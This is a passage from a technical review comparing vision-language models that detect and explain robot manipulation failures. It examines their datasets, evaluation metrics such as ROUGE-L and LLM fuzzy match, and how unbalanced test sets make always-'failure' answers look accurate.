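In one published example, the reference is "No, the robot gripper fails to close", and AHA's answer adds the words "the gripper" at the end. This answer is correct but scores 2 × 7 / (9 + 7) = 0.875. If a model wrote "yaw" instead of "roll" in the ten-word answer about the roll angle quoted earlier, it would name the wrong axis but score 2 × 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.90.

ROUGE-L also rewards a model for matching the template's wording. For a run in which the robot dropped a hockey stick, the reference reads "the robot slip the object out of its gripper". AHA reproduced this sentence, including the grammatical error, and scored 1.00. GPT-4o answered that the arm "fails to hold the hockey stick securely", which a person would probably accept, but it scored only 0.38.

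Cosine similarity, which REFLECT used to match sounds with labels, here compares the vectors of the two texts. It depends less on exact wording, but two sentences that differ only in "roll" and "yaw" would probably still score as very similar. The third measure, LLM fuzzy match, uses a separate language model (Claude 3 Sonnet) to compare the meaning of the answer with that of the reference.

The published scores give reason to doubt fuzzy match, though it sounds like the fairest of the three measures. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an open model whose training recipe AHA follows, got only 8% of the verdicts right on AHA's test set but still scored 0.648 on fuzzy match. Its answer to the hockey-stick question merely described a robot arm grabbing a hockey stick. The score is also unstable, so a lead of a few points means very little. When Duan and colleagues replaced Llama-2 with Vicuna, a similar language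 model, fuzzy match on one test set rose from 0.633 to 0.851, while cosine similarity fell slightly and the verdicts stayed the same.

Part of the problem may be that the verdict and the explanation share a score. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute fuzzy match on the explanation alone so that the verdict doesn't affect the score. They also object that AHA's evaluation uses hand-written rules to extract the verdict from free text, so formatting can lower a model's score. Even a correctly extracted verdict may contradict the explanation. In one of their examples, the output of an untrained Qwen2.5-VL included reasoning that the robot seemed to have moved the object successfully, followed by the answer "No".

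### AHA's results and the missing successes

Duan and colleagues tested AHA on three datasets kept out of training. The AHA test set has about 11,000 questions from ten other RLBench tasks. ManiSkill-Fail has 130 questions from four tasks in a different simulator, again made with FailGen. The third set is adapted from RoboFail's recordings of a real arm and covers seven tasks. The table gives the results from the ICLR version of the paper. "GPT-4o + 5" is GPT-4o with five worked examples in its prompt.

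| Test set and measure | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o + 5 | AHA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA test: binary success | 0.080 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.702 |
| AHA test: ROUGE-L | 0.061 | 0.251 | 0.226 | 0.446 |
| AHA test: cosine similarity | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.380 | 0.583 |
| AHA test: fuzzy match | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.768 |
| ManiSkill-Fail: binary success | 0.022 | 0.688 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
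| ManiSkill-Fail: ROUGE-L | 0.000 | 0.142 | 0.341 | 0.600 |
| ManiSkill-Fail: cosine similarity | 0.208 | 0.335 | 0.429 | 0.681 |
| ManiSkill-Fail: fuzzy match | 0.270 | 0.453 | 0.630 | 0.633 |
| RoboFail: binary success | 0.000 | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| RoboFail: ROUGE-L | 0.000 | 0.114 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| RoboFail: cosine similarity | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.429 | 0.471 |
| RoboFail: fuzzy match | 0.404 | 0.438 | 0.418 | 0.465 |

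AHA leads in almost every comparison, with the widest margins on ROUGE-L and cosine similarity in simulation, where FailGen's templates supply the reference answers. With five examples of the template in its prompt, GPT-4o nearly matches AHA on ManiSkill-Fail's verdicts and fuzzy match. On RoboFail, the only set of real recordings, AHA scores 0.643 against GPT-4o's 0.571 for verdicts and 0.465 against 0.418 for fuzzy match, while its lead on ROUGE-L and cosine similarity falls to about 0.04, from at least 0.20 in simulation. The verdict scores are consistent with a set of 56 questions, of which AHA got 36 right and GPT-4o 32, and a lead of four questions would be too small to establish that simulated training carries over to real robots.

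A worse problem with the binary scores is that AHA's data contain only failures, according to Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) in *I-FailSense*, so accuracy on them is a failure detection rate. A program that always answered "no" would score 1.000 on AHA's test set. ManiSkill-Fail comes from the same software, and the same program would match AHA's perfect score on it. RoboFail's runs all fail too, although a question about a single subtask could concern a step that worked, and the published results don't separate questions about successful steps from those about failed ones. AHA-13B got about 30% of its own test questions wrong, so it had apparently not learned to answer "no" every time, but the table doesn't show how often it would report a failure in a successful run.

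Qi and colleagues used AHA's code to generate new RLBench and ManiSkill data, and balanced their test sets between successes and failures, so guessing would score 0.50. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 RLBench examples with explanations reached an accuracy of 0.640 on three new tasks. Adding 8,000 examples labeled only as success or failure raised it to 0.726. Both results are better than chance but leave considerable room for improvement.

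Their own model, ARMOR, reached 0.917 on the same test. It produces the verdict with a small separate classifier, which removes the need to parse text. It then reruns with its previous verdict and explanation added to the prompt, for up to four rounds and along three parallel attempts, and keeps the attempt with the lowest value of

C = H(verdict) + 0.1 × H(explanation)

H is entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one answer. The extra rounds mostly improve the explanations, whose fuzzy-match score rose from 0.475 to 0.717. However, low entropy is only a sign of confidence, and the model could be confidently wrong about unfamiliar kinds of failure. The failures in both simulated tests belonged to modes included in its training.

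Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations also stay close to the failure scenarios in its training data and that it doesn't cover every kind of failure. Its scores improved as the training set grew from 3,000 to 60,000 examples, but adding examples of the same seven failure modes doesn't extend its coverage to others. For future work, they suggest running trained controllers in simulation and collecting the mistakes that occur naturally. These runs would probably include more toppled glasses, but someone would still have to decide that a toppled glass should be labeled.

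### RoboFAC: more questions and a filter on surprises

*RoboFAC* broadens both the inputs and the questions. Its models take video instead of a grid of stills, and its data include moving scenes, such as stacking cubes on a spinning disc. The dataset contains 8,960 simulated failures, 480 real failures and 1,282 successful runs, which together yield 78,623 questions with answers. The simulated failures come from replacing part of a scripted run with faulty code, and people produced the real ones by remotely controlling a small robot arm.

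The failure taxonomy describes each stage of a task by the time (t), the gripper's position (p) and orientation (q), how far the gripper is closed (G), and the object the robot handles (b). Five of the six failure types are errors in one of these variables, and the sixth is a missing stage.

| Level | Failure type | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | Step omission | The plan lacks a required stage |
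| Task planning | Wrong object | The robot handles some object other than b |
| Motion planning | Position deviation | The gripper goes to p + δp |
| Motion planning | Orientation deviation | An extra rotation δq changes q |
| Execution control | Grasping error | The gripper closes less than G |
| Execution control | Timing error | The stage happens at t + δt or t − δt |

This list merges AHA's incomplete grasp and slip, adds timing, and replaces the wrong order of steps with a missing step. It covers no more side effects than AHA's does, because all five quantities describe the robot's own action rather than objects it was supposed to leave alone. The definitions include a set of all the objects in the scene, but only to cover cases where the robot picks the wrong one.

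*RoboFAC* asks eight types of question about a video:

- Task identification: what is the robot doing?
- Task planning: what stages does the task consist of?
- Failure detection: did the robot complete the task?
- Failure identification: which type of error occurred?
- Failure locating: in which stage did it occur?
- Failure explanation: why did the task fail, in detail?
- High-level correction: which steps would recover the task?
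- Low-level correction: which way should the gripper move?

The answers to the first five come directly from the record of what the researchers inserted. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers to the other three from the video and that record, and people checked them. GPT-4o could in theory have mentioned a toppled glass in one of its explanations.

A model trained on the simulated data would have few side effects to learn from. Quality control checks each simulated run for unexpected collisions and discards it if the surroundings change unexpectedly, so the remaining runs show faulty arms in rooms where almost nothing else goes wrong. The aim is to remove spurious failures, which is reasonable when every failure must match the fault in its label. But the check is close to a side-effect detector, and it is used only to discard runs. The discarded runs could easily be kept in a separate set, each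 labeled with the detected change.

The RoboFAC models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. As with AHA, training changed the language model and the component that connects it to the image encoder, but not the encoder. The training data was 60,000 questions about simulated tasks, with none about real ones. Training the larger model took about a day on four consumer graphics cards. The score combines multiple-choice accuracy for detecting, identifying and locating failures with a language model's marks for the other answers.

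| Test videos | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | RoboFAC-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, short tasks | 14.26 | 61.50 | 82.74 |
| Simulated, medium tasks | 11.73 | 53.81 | 84.92 |
| Simulated, long tasks | 38.84 | 42.46 | 81.78 |
| Simulated, moving scenes | 18.00 | 45.82 | 83.28 |
| Real | 50.96 | 65.89 | 68.94 |

RoboFAC-7B leads GPT-4o by 21 to 39 points in simulation but by only 3 on real video. General-purpose models did slightly better than RoboFAC at detecting failures in the real recordings. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are much stronger, so that small lead has probably gone. The drop in scores from simulation to real video has at least two possible causes: the scenes look different, and the failures may too. Navasardyan and colleagues sort FailBench's recordings by how each failure arose, on the grounds that this affects how it looks on video.

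Successes make up only about 11% of RoboFAC's simulated runs and 20% of its real ones. If the test questions have the same proportions, a program that always reported a failure would score about 0.89 on simulated runs and 0.80 on real ones. *KITE* greatly improves failure detection on the simulated runs, but its final score of 0.88 may be no better than always reporting a failure.

### I-FailSense: a good run with the wrong instruction

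Grislain and colleagues create failures with less work by changing the instruction and leaving the run alone. They take recordings of successful runs, keep the original instruction for half of them, and label these as successes. They give the rest a different instruction from the same category of task and label them as failures. For instance, a recording of a robot turning a pink block to the right might be paired with an instruction to turn it left. The arm moves smoothly throughout, so the model has to compare what happened with the instruction. AHA's data contain few such cases, because about 85% of its failures concern how the arm moves or grips.

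The recordings come from CALVIN, a simulator with 34 tasks in a fixed scene of blocks, lights, a drawer and a slider. I-FailSense is a version of PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. The researchers first train the connection between the image encoder and the language model, plus small add-on layers inside the language model. They then freeze all of this and train three classifiers attached at different depths of the language model. The final verdict is a weighted vote in which each classifier has one vote and the VLM's answer has two, so the VLM's answer is final unless all three classifiers give the opposite one. The output is "success" or "fail" without an explanation.

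Because this test set contains both outcomes, it can expose a bias towards either answer. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall for a single camera:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct instructions accepted | Wrong instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.576 | 25% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.680 | 92% | 41% |
| I-FailSense | 0.906 | 94% | 87% |

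I-FailSense is clearly the best of the three at judging outcomes. GPT-4o would have come first on a set with only failures, with a score of 94%, but it also labeled three-quarters of the successful runs as failures.

Grislain and colleagues rebuilt a test set of 400 failures with AHA's method, and I-FailSense detected 89% of them without training on AHA's data. AHA-13B, which was trained on that data, had scored 70% on its original test set. Grislain and colleagues conclude that learning to match motion with instructions also helps a model detect dropped objects and missed grasps. This is plausible, since both tasks require checking whether the robot did what was asked. But the result is hard to interpret, because a model that answers "fail" whenever a scene looks unfamiliar would also do well on a test set containing only failures.

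Some evidence supports the second explanation. I-FailSense was also tested on a balanced set made from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings. With two cameras, the version trained only in simulation caught 92% of the wrong instructions, but it also rejected 68% of the correct ones. Training the three classifiers on real recordings instead raised accuracy from 0.620 to 0.743, about the same as the 0.754 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B achieved with no such training. I-FailSense is less than half that model's size, which is an advantage on a robot with limited computing power.

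Swapping instructions also produces examples of side effects, because it changes the set of expected changes, E, but leaves the observed changes, O, as they were. If the robot turned the block to the right and the new instruction is to turn it left, the turn to the right is now in O − E, and the original instruction accurately describes it. I-FailSense's training reduces this to a single label, "fail", but the same pairs could instead train a model to describe what the robot did that nobody had requested. They would cover only the main thing the arm did in each recording, because no instruction in the dataset describes accidents such as the robot's elbow knocking over a glass.

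## Models trained with recordings of real robots

AHA and the RoboFAC models did much better in simulation than on real video. Training on real recordings should narrow that gap, but failures are scarce because researchers mostly record robots succeeding, to teach other robots. When a real run does fail, the cause isn't already known, as it is when a fault is deliberately inserted in simulation. Researchers therefore have to find or construct failures and have people or software write the explanations.

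### Two photographs and one probability

The earliest system here, Contrastive λ-Repformer, avoids the second problem by giving no explanation. Goko, Kambara and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Task Success Prediction for Open-Vocabulary Manipulation Based on Multi-Level Aligned Representations*. It takes an instruction and two photographs from the robot's own camera, one from before the robot acts and one from after, and outputs the probability that the robot did what the instruction asked.

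The model turns each photograph into three groups of vectors and joins them. Several image encoders supply the first group, which preserves colours, textures and shapes. The second comes from CLIP, the model REFLECT used to match pictures with state labels. For the third, an older VLM called InstructBLIP describes the photograph in words, and text encoders convert the description into vectors. If h stands for the joined vectors of the first photograph and h′ for those of the second, the comparison takes two steps:

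h_diff = CrossAttn(h′, h)

h_align = CrossAttn(h_diff, instruction)

CrossAttn is cross-attention, which uses one input to select and combine the relevant parts of another. The first step represents what differs between the photographs, and the second relates that difference to the instruction. A small network then turns h_align into the probability. Goko and colleagues explain that the second step is needed because the photographs can differ even when the robot has failed, for example when a can falls over.

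In the mug kitchen example, h_diff is a rough version of O, the set of observed changes, and it could contain some trace of the tipped glass. The model then compresses everything into one number, and training rewards it only for keeping information that helps predict the verdict.

The training data came from RT-1, a large collection of real robot runs with success labels. In 43.6% of the runs labeled as failures, the robot had actually succeeded. Goko and colleagues paired those runs with a different, randomly chosen instruction, which made the failure label correct. The finished dataset has 13,915 runs, of which 10,000 are successes. I-FailSense later used much the same method by design, rather than to fix wrong labels.

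The model's accuracy was 80.8% on a balanced test set of 1,000 runs, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4V with six worked examples. Five people averaged 90% on a sample of 100 runs. Without further training, the model scored 60% on 112 runs by a different robot, while GPT-4V scored 59% and people 79%. The human scores suggest that two photographs from a robot's head often don't show the outcome, because the arm hides the object or the object is partly outside the picture.

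The first group of vectors accounted for nearly all of the accuracy. Alone, it gave an accuracy of 80.4%, while the written descriptions alone gave 61.8%. The descriptions could also be wrong. In one test run the robot opened a drawer, but InstructBLIP described the drawer as already open in the first photograph. It also described a can of soda as lying on its side in the drawer in the first photograph and as being on top of the drawer in the second. A program that listed side effects by comparing the two descriptions would report that the can had moved, although the error about the drawer gives reason to doubt what InstructBLIP reported about the can.

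### Failures made from successful recordings

Pacaud and colleagues wanted Guardian to give reasons, so they needed failures with known causes. They started from successful runs in RLBench, the simulator used for AHA, and in BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings. Each run is divided into subtasks.

| Check | Source | Failure | How they made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Both | Wrong object; wrong state or placement; wrong order | A language model alters the plan |
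| Planning | Both | Missing or contradictory subtasks | Fixed rules alter the plan |
| Execution | RLBench | Gripper stays open; imprecise grasp or push; wrong object; wrong state or placement | A program changes the robot's action |
| Execution | BridgeData V2 | Instruction doesn't match the action | A language model or a swapped preposition changes the instruction |
| Execution | BridgeData V2 | No progress | The first image replaces the last one |

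Pacaud and colleagues' dataset, GuardianFail-36k, has about 21,000 simulated and 16,000 real examples, balanced between successes and failures. To get more real successes, they also reversed some recordings. For example, swapping the first and last images turns "open drawer" into "close drawer".

These methods take little effort, but they make the data less realistic. Each "no progress" example consists of two identical images. Real cameras almost never produce these, so a program could detect every such example by comparing pixels. Reversing a recording works for a drawer, but if the robot had knocked over a glass along the way, the reversed pair would show a fallen glass becoming upright. Every real recording was originally of a successful run, so the real half of the dataset probably contains few accidents.

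Pacaud and colleagues checked whether their failure types were realistic by running a trained robot controller on 92 RLBench tasks and labelling three failures per task by hand. The mix of types was similar to that in the constructed data, which supports their choice of failure types for simulated robots. For real robots, they collected a smaller dataset, UR5-Fail, in which an arm with three cameras worked on its own and people labelled each subtask as a success or failure.

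### Separate pictures and written reasoning

Guardian's planning and execution checks each return a verdict and a failure category. The planning check uses a single front view, and the execution check uses every camera.

To avoid the loss of detail in AHA's single grid, Guardian's encoder processes each picture separately, at 448 by 448 pixels. Pacaud and colleagues trained the same base model, InternVL3-8B, on simulated execution failures in both formats and measured its accuracy:

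| Cameras | One grid | Separate pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Four | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Using separate pictures instead of one grid makes little difference with one camera, when the grid holds only two pictures, but is nine points better with four cameras, when the grid would hold eight. The advantage might be even larger for small objects in the background, but the test did not cover them.

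A larger VLM, InternVL3-38B, wrote the reasoning for the training examples. It received the reason for the failure along with the images, the text, the objects' identities and locations, and the robot's state. For a plan, it checked each step in turn and then the whole plan. For an action, it described the before image, then the after image, and analysed whether the robot had completed the subtask. A typical trace is 118 tokens, or somewhat under 100 words.

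Training on these traces helped, but writing them out at test time added little. The scores below are averages over four test sets.

| Training | Output at test time | Execution | Planning | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Verdict | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Verdicts, with and without reasoning | Verdict | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning and verdict | 0.83 | 0.84 | 4.3 |

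Skipping the reasoning produces an answer six times faster, which is enough when the answer is only used to decide whether the robot should try again. A person who wants to know what happened still needs the reasoning.

On held-out tasks from the two sources used in training, Guardian scored as follows:

| Model | RLBench, execution | RLBench, planning | BridgeData V2, execution | BridgeData V2, planning |
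|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Guardian | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The large general models nearly match Guardian on plans but trail it by 10 to 24 points on actions. Guardian has an advantage here because the same procedures produced its training failures and these test failures. On UR5-Fail, training only on real recordings from BridgeData V2 lowered accuracy from 0.73 to 0.69, while adding the simulated data raised it to 0.83.

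### A pot on the wrong side of the burner

Guardian gave a wrong answer for a pair from the BridgeData V2 test set involving a pot and a burner. Sets E and O from the mug kitchen help locate the mistake.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| E, the expected change | Pot moved to the right burner, below it |
| O, the observed change | Pot moved to the right burner, above it |
| E − O | Pot below the burner |
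| O − E | Pot above the burner |
| Correct verdict | Failure |
| Guardian's verdict | Success |

The pot has moved, so this can't be a "no progress" example. The failure must come from a changed instruction, meaning that the robot followed its original instruction and the run fails only under the new wording. Guardian correctly recognised the move to the burner but missed that the pot was on the wrong side of it.

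This error is typical of Guardian. In a breakdown added to a later version of the paper, the model accepts 91% of successful actions and detects 76% of failed ones. It detects 96% of "no progress" failures and 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but only 61% of cases in which the right object ends up in the wrong state or place. This last category is the closest to side effects such as a tipped glass, which is also an object in the wrong state. However, the test questions named the object, and a tipped glass that the question doesn't mention is probably harder to detect.

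Pacaud and colleagues also had a person read 300 of Guardian's traces and find the first mistake in each one that led to a wrong verdict. In 68% to 93% of these cases, depending on the dataset, the first mistake was in the description of the images rather than the analysis. The final answer always agreed with the written analysis, so Pacaud and colleagues conclude that a trace accurately shows how Guardian reached its decision. That seems too strong. Agreement rules out contradictions like the one in Qwen2.5-VL's output, but a model could reach a verdict early and then write an analysis to fit it.

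### Many verdicts and few explanations

Warehouse robots' logs often record whether an item arrived, but a person has to take the time to explain why it didn't. Qi and colleagues designed ARMOR to train on many success-or-failure labels and few written explanations. Their own warehouse dataset, Sparrow, provided 3,000 training videos with only these labels and 600 that also had explanations. To test whether labels from one workplace help in another, they also combined Sparrow's 3,000 labeled videos with 600 explained videos from a second warehouse dataset, ARMBench.

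The simplest approach, ordinary fine-tuning on all the videos with the explanation left blank where none exists, teaches the model to leave explanations blank. On ARMBench, the fuzzy-match score for explanations was 0.007 with this approach, compared with 0.609 after fine-tuning on the explained videos alone.

ARMOR's classifier for the verdict and its text generator share one encoder and one language model, so verdict-only videos can still improve the parts that both use. Training begins with correct answers. The model learns to predict the verdict and the explanation from the video, and then to predict either one when given the other. After that it practises on its own drafts for three rounds per video, with the loss

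loss = sum over rounds t of [ BCE(lₜ, l) + d × NTP(eₜ, e) ]

Here l is the correct verdict, e is the reference explanation, and lₜ and eₜ are the model's answers in round t. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is large when the model gives the correct verdict a low probability, and NTP (next-token prediction loss) is large when it gives the tokens of the reference explanation low probabilities. The value of d is 1 if the video has a reference explanation and 0 if not. When d is 0, the model still drafts an explanation and uses it in the next round, but there is no reference to score the draft against.

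As in the simulated tests, guessing scores 0.50 on verdicts.

| Model | Sparrow, verdict | Sparrow, explanation | ARMBench, verdict | ARMBench, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.453 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.349 |
| Claude 3.7 with three examples | 0.650 | 0.407 | 0.650 | 0.685 |
| Fine-tuning, explained videos only | 0.523 | 0.278 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Fine-tuning, all videos | 0.620 | 0.245 | 0.495 | 0.007 |
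| ARMOR | 0.733 | 0.503 | 0.725 | 0.698 |

ARMOR leads throughout, but real warehouses are clearly harder than simulation, where 99% of its ManiSkill verdicts were correct. On ARMBench, its explanations are barely better than those of Claude 3.7, a general model from early 2025 with three examples in its prompt. Claude 3.7 also computed the fuzzy-match scores, including those for its own explanations, but the two models are about level on ROUGE-L too (0.721 and 0.725).

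More written explanations would improve the results considerably. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of explained ARMBench videos from 600 to 1,500, the verdict score rose to 0.813 and the explanation score to 0.831. With only 100 explained videos, the scores fell to 0.620 and 0.427. The separate classifier accounts for most of the gain in verdicts. In simulation, it reached 0.897 without any training on earlier answers, compared with 0.917 for the full method. The rest of the training mainly improves the explanations.

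One ARMBench case is similar to the broken glass. A robot picked up a book and its cover fell off, which the human annotator described as damage to the item. ARMOR's verdict was correct in every round, but it first explained that the arm had struck something, and later that the robot had put the book in the wrong place. None of its explanations mentioned the cover. A log that stored only the verdict would show a correct detection, while someone reading the explanation would look for a misplaced book.

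### Corrections drawn on the picture

Both sets of warehouse videos came from ordinary operation, but Zeng, Zhou and colleagues collected most of their failures by remote control for *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025). Their dataset, ViFailback, has 5,202 runs of a two-armed robot on 100 tasks, 4,545 of them failures. People steered the robot in 4,995 runs, and a trained controller did so in the other 207.

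To speed up the labelling, annotators mark corrections directly on a video frame with a mouse. There are seven symbols:

- A straight arrow says which way to move the gripper, in red for forward or backward, green for left or right, and blue for up or down.
- A curved arrow gives a rotation.
- A crosshair marks the correct target.
- Two linked crosshairs mark things that should line up.
- An ON or OFF label tells the gripper to open or close.
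- A prohibition sign tells an arm to hold still.
- A rewind icon sends an arm or an object back to its earlier state.

Annotators also use menus to choose the failure type, the moment the failure began and the movement that would fix it. A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then uses the marks and choices to write a cause and general advice, which people check and correct.

The dataset's 58,128 question-and-answer pairs cover 11 question types, as well as drawing symbols. In the benchmark, six of these types are multiple choice and five are open questions. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the training runs to make ViFailback-8B. The scores are percentages.

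| Question | Form | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ViFailback-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot complete the task? | Closed | 90.0 | 93.1 | 98.2 |
| In which frame does the failure start? | Closed | 31.2 | 47.6 | 92.6 |
| Which subtask failed? | Closed | 10.3 | 33.5 | 93.5 |
| What type of failure is it? | Closed | 37.1 | 40.7 | 90.8 |
| Which movement would avoid it? | Closed | 32.0 | 58.1 | 93.2 |
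| Which movement would correct it? | Closed | 20.1 | 49.9 | 95.9 |
| Avoiding movement, after a full diagnosis | Open | 12.8 | 13.0 | 48.0 |
| Correcting movement, after a full diagnosis | Open | 16.5 | 26.9 | 65.3 |
| Why did the task fail? | Open | 52.0 | 53.7 | 84.0 |
| General advice to avoid the failure | Open | 43.5 | 21.9 | 85.4 |
| General advice to recover | Open | 41.9 | 47.6 | 81.8 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because a program that always answered "failed" would score 89%, and the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B is only one point above that. The 89% assumes that 445 of the 500 test runs failed, which fits the percentages for most of the models on the questions about failed runs.

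The large gains are in the other rows, and they also need careful interpretation. Only 80 of the 500 test runs involve tasks absent from training. Without the training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on the four-option question about the failed subtask. A model that simply missed the mistake should score near chance. The untrained model seems to have followed a different convention, perhaps choosing the step where the failure became visible instead of the one where it began. If so, part of the gain comes from learning how these annotators label failures.

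The model scores much lower on movements when it has to diagnose the run itself than when it is given the key frame and failure type and chooses from a list of answers. Drawing the symbols is even harder. ViFailback-8B scored 38.7% on that task, although its corrections still helped a real robot recover from mistakes.

### Who wrote the references, and what nobody asked

The four projects differ in where their reference explanations come from and how they mark free text, but not in what they ask about.

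| System | Who or what wrote the explanations | How free text was scored | Any question about objects outside the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-Repformer | Nobody; it has only verdicts | Not applicable | No |
| Guardian | InternVL3-38B, given the cause | Not scored against a reference; a person checked 300 traces | No |
| ARMOR | People in warehouses; AHA's templates in simulation | Claude 3.7 and ROUGE-L | No |
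| ViFailback | Qwen3-VL-235B, corrected by people | GPT-4o, from 0 to 1 | No |

With ARMOR's warehouse prompt, the model has to say whether the robot successfully transported the object. A complete answer doesn't have to mention that the robot knocked another item out of the bin on the way. In ViFailback, the model has to give the root cause of a failure in at most 60 words. ViFailback's instructions for scoring movements allow full marks for any answer that includes everything in the reference, so a model could probably mention a toppled glass without losing points, though it wouldn't gain any. Under ROUGE-L, the extra words would have lowered the score.

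Guardian's traces come closest to an inventory of the scene, because they describe both images before judging the action. In one training example, the robot grasps a box of crackers, and the trace describes the scene in the second image as one that "remains similar with the same items on the table". This is a claim that there were no side effects, or at least that nothing disappeared. But InternVL3-38B generated it with access to information about the requested action, and Guardian's test scores would not change if it were false. The same format could become a side-effect report if people or a simulator checked both descriptions object by object.

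ViFailback has two other features that are useful for reporting side effects. One of its four failure types is human intervention, so models must separate some of what a person did from what the robot did, as they would in a side-effect report. This type applies only when the person makes the task impossible, so it excludes a housemate who moves the kettle without preventing the task. The second feature is a rewind icon, which would mean "put this back as it was" if drawn on a glass lying on its side. Annotators could have used the icon to mark side effects, but their job was to mark what would help the robot recover from a failure and complete the task.

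## Success judgments tested across many robots

Guardian, ARMOR and ViFailback-8B scored best on recordings that resembled their training data. Someone who buys a robot needs a model that also works in rooms and on robots that its developers never filmed. Most research on whether models can do this uses their simplest output, a judgment of whether the task succeeded.

### One question for every task

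In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) framed success detection as a question that fits any task: "Did the robot successfully ...?", followed by the instruction. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on short clips that people had labelled. Unlike AHA's developers, they trained the vision layers and left the language model unchanged.

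The real-robot test used an arm that put small, medium and large gears into a basket or took them out. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last, so an attempt did not count if the gear was in place from the start. For comparison, each of the six tasks had its own image classifier. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the tasks.

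| Test | One classifier per task | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera as in training | 97–99% | 82–96% |
| Camera at the back of the basket | 51–86% | 76–91% |
| Extra pegs and a board in the basket | 72–94% | 82–96% |

Flamingo was worse than the classifiers in familiar conditions but lost less than 8 points when the camera moved, while some of the classifiers dropped to chance. New tasks were harder than new camera positions. In a simulated playroom, Flamingo scored 59% on tasks absent from its training, compared with about 88% for people. On videos that people filmed with head-mounted cameras, it scored 99% on the training set and 62% on new videos.

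A model does better on the test with the pegs and board if it ignores them. That makes sense for judging success, but if the arm had pushed a peg aside, a list of side effects would have to include that.

### Fourteen sources

FailBench applies the same yes-or-no question to many robots. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections and kept 14 of them, twelve real and two simulated. Each had to show a robot carrying out a whole task, come with its own outcome labels, and add a robot, a kind of task or a kind of failure that the others lacked. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels.

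| How the failures arose | Sources | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| On their own, while a controller or a person operated the robot | 8 | 848 |
| Someone staged or scripted the mistake | 3 | 168 |
| Someone made the failure afterwards from an existing recording | 2 | 100 |
| Not documented | 1 | 60 |

Navasardyan and colleagues report that 75% of the failures occurred naturally. The counts above give 72%, and 75% matches the share of all 2,197 attempts that come from the first eight sources. By contrast, all the failures in the training data of AHA and Guardian were constructed.

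The evaluation covered thirteen models, using each developer's own prompt where one existed. Each model's score is its mean balanced accuracy over the thirteen sources that contain both successes and failures.

| Model | Made for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General use | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General use | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General use | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | General use | 0.69 |
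| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General use | 0.65 |
| Guardian | Detecting failures | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Scoring attempts | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 |
| ViFailback-8B | Detecting failures | 0.59 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General use | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Detecting failures | 0.51 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Detecting failures | 0.50 |

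The last entry is the version of I-FailSense trained in the CALVIN simulator. Every model built to judge robots scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest one.

### What fine-tuning cost

Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the model that each detector started from, with the same prompt and images, to check whether general-purpose models lead only because they are larger or newer.

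| Fine-tuned model | Score | Base model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | PaliGemma 2 | 0.506 |

All five score below their base models, but Guardian and FailSense-Calvin-3B are close enough to theirs to be called tied. Guardian beat its base model on the two sources its own developers released, scoring 0.74 and 0.85 against 0.58 and 0.56, but averaged lower on the other eleven, with 0.596 against 0.639. It seems to have learned how failures look in those two sources while getting somewhat worse at judging the rest.

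RoboFAC-7B did badly even on real recordings from its own developers. It called all 30 failures failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes, so its balanced accuracy was (30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.53. The developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set with 960 failures and 244 successes. If RoboFAC-7B made the same errors in those proportions, its accuracy would be

(960/1204) × (30/30) + (244/1204) × (2/30) = 0.811

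which is within half a point of the published figure. An unbalanced test set had made a model that nearly always answers "failure" look good.

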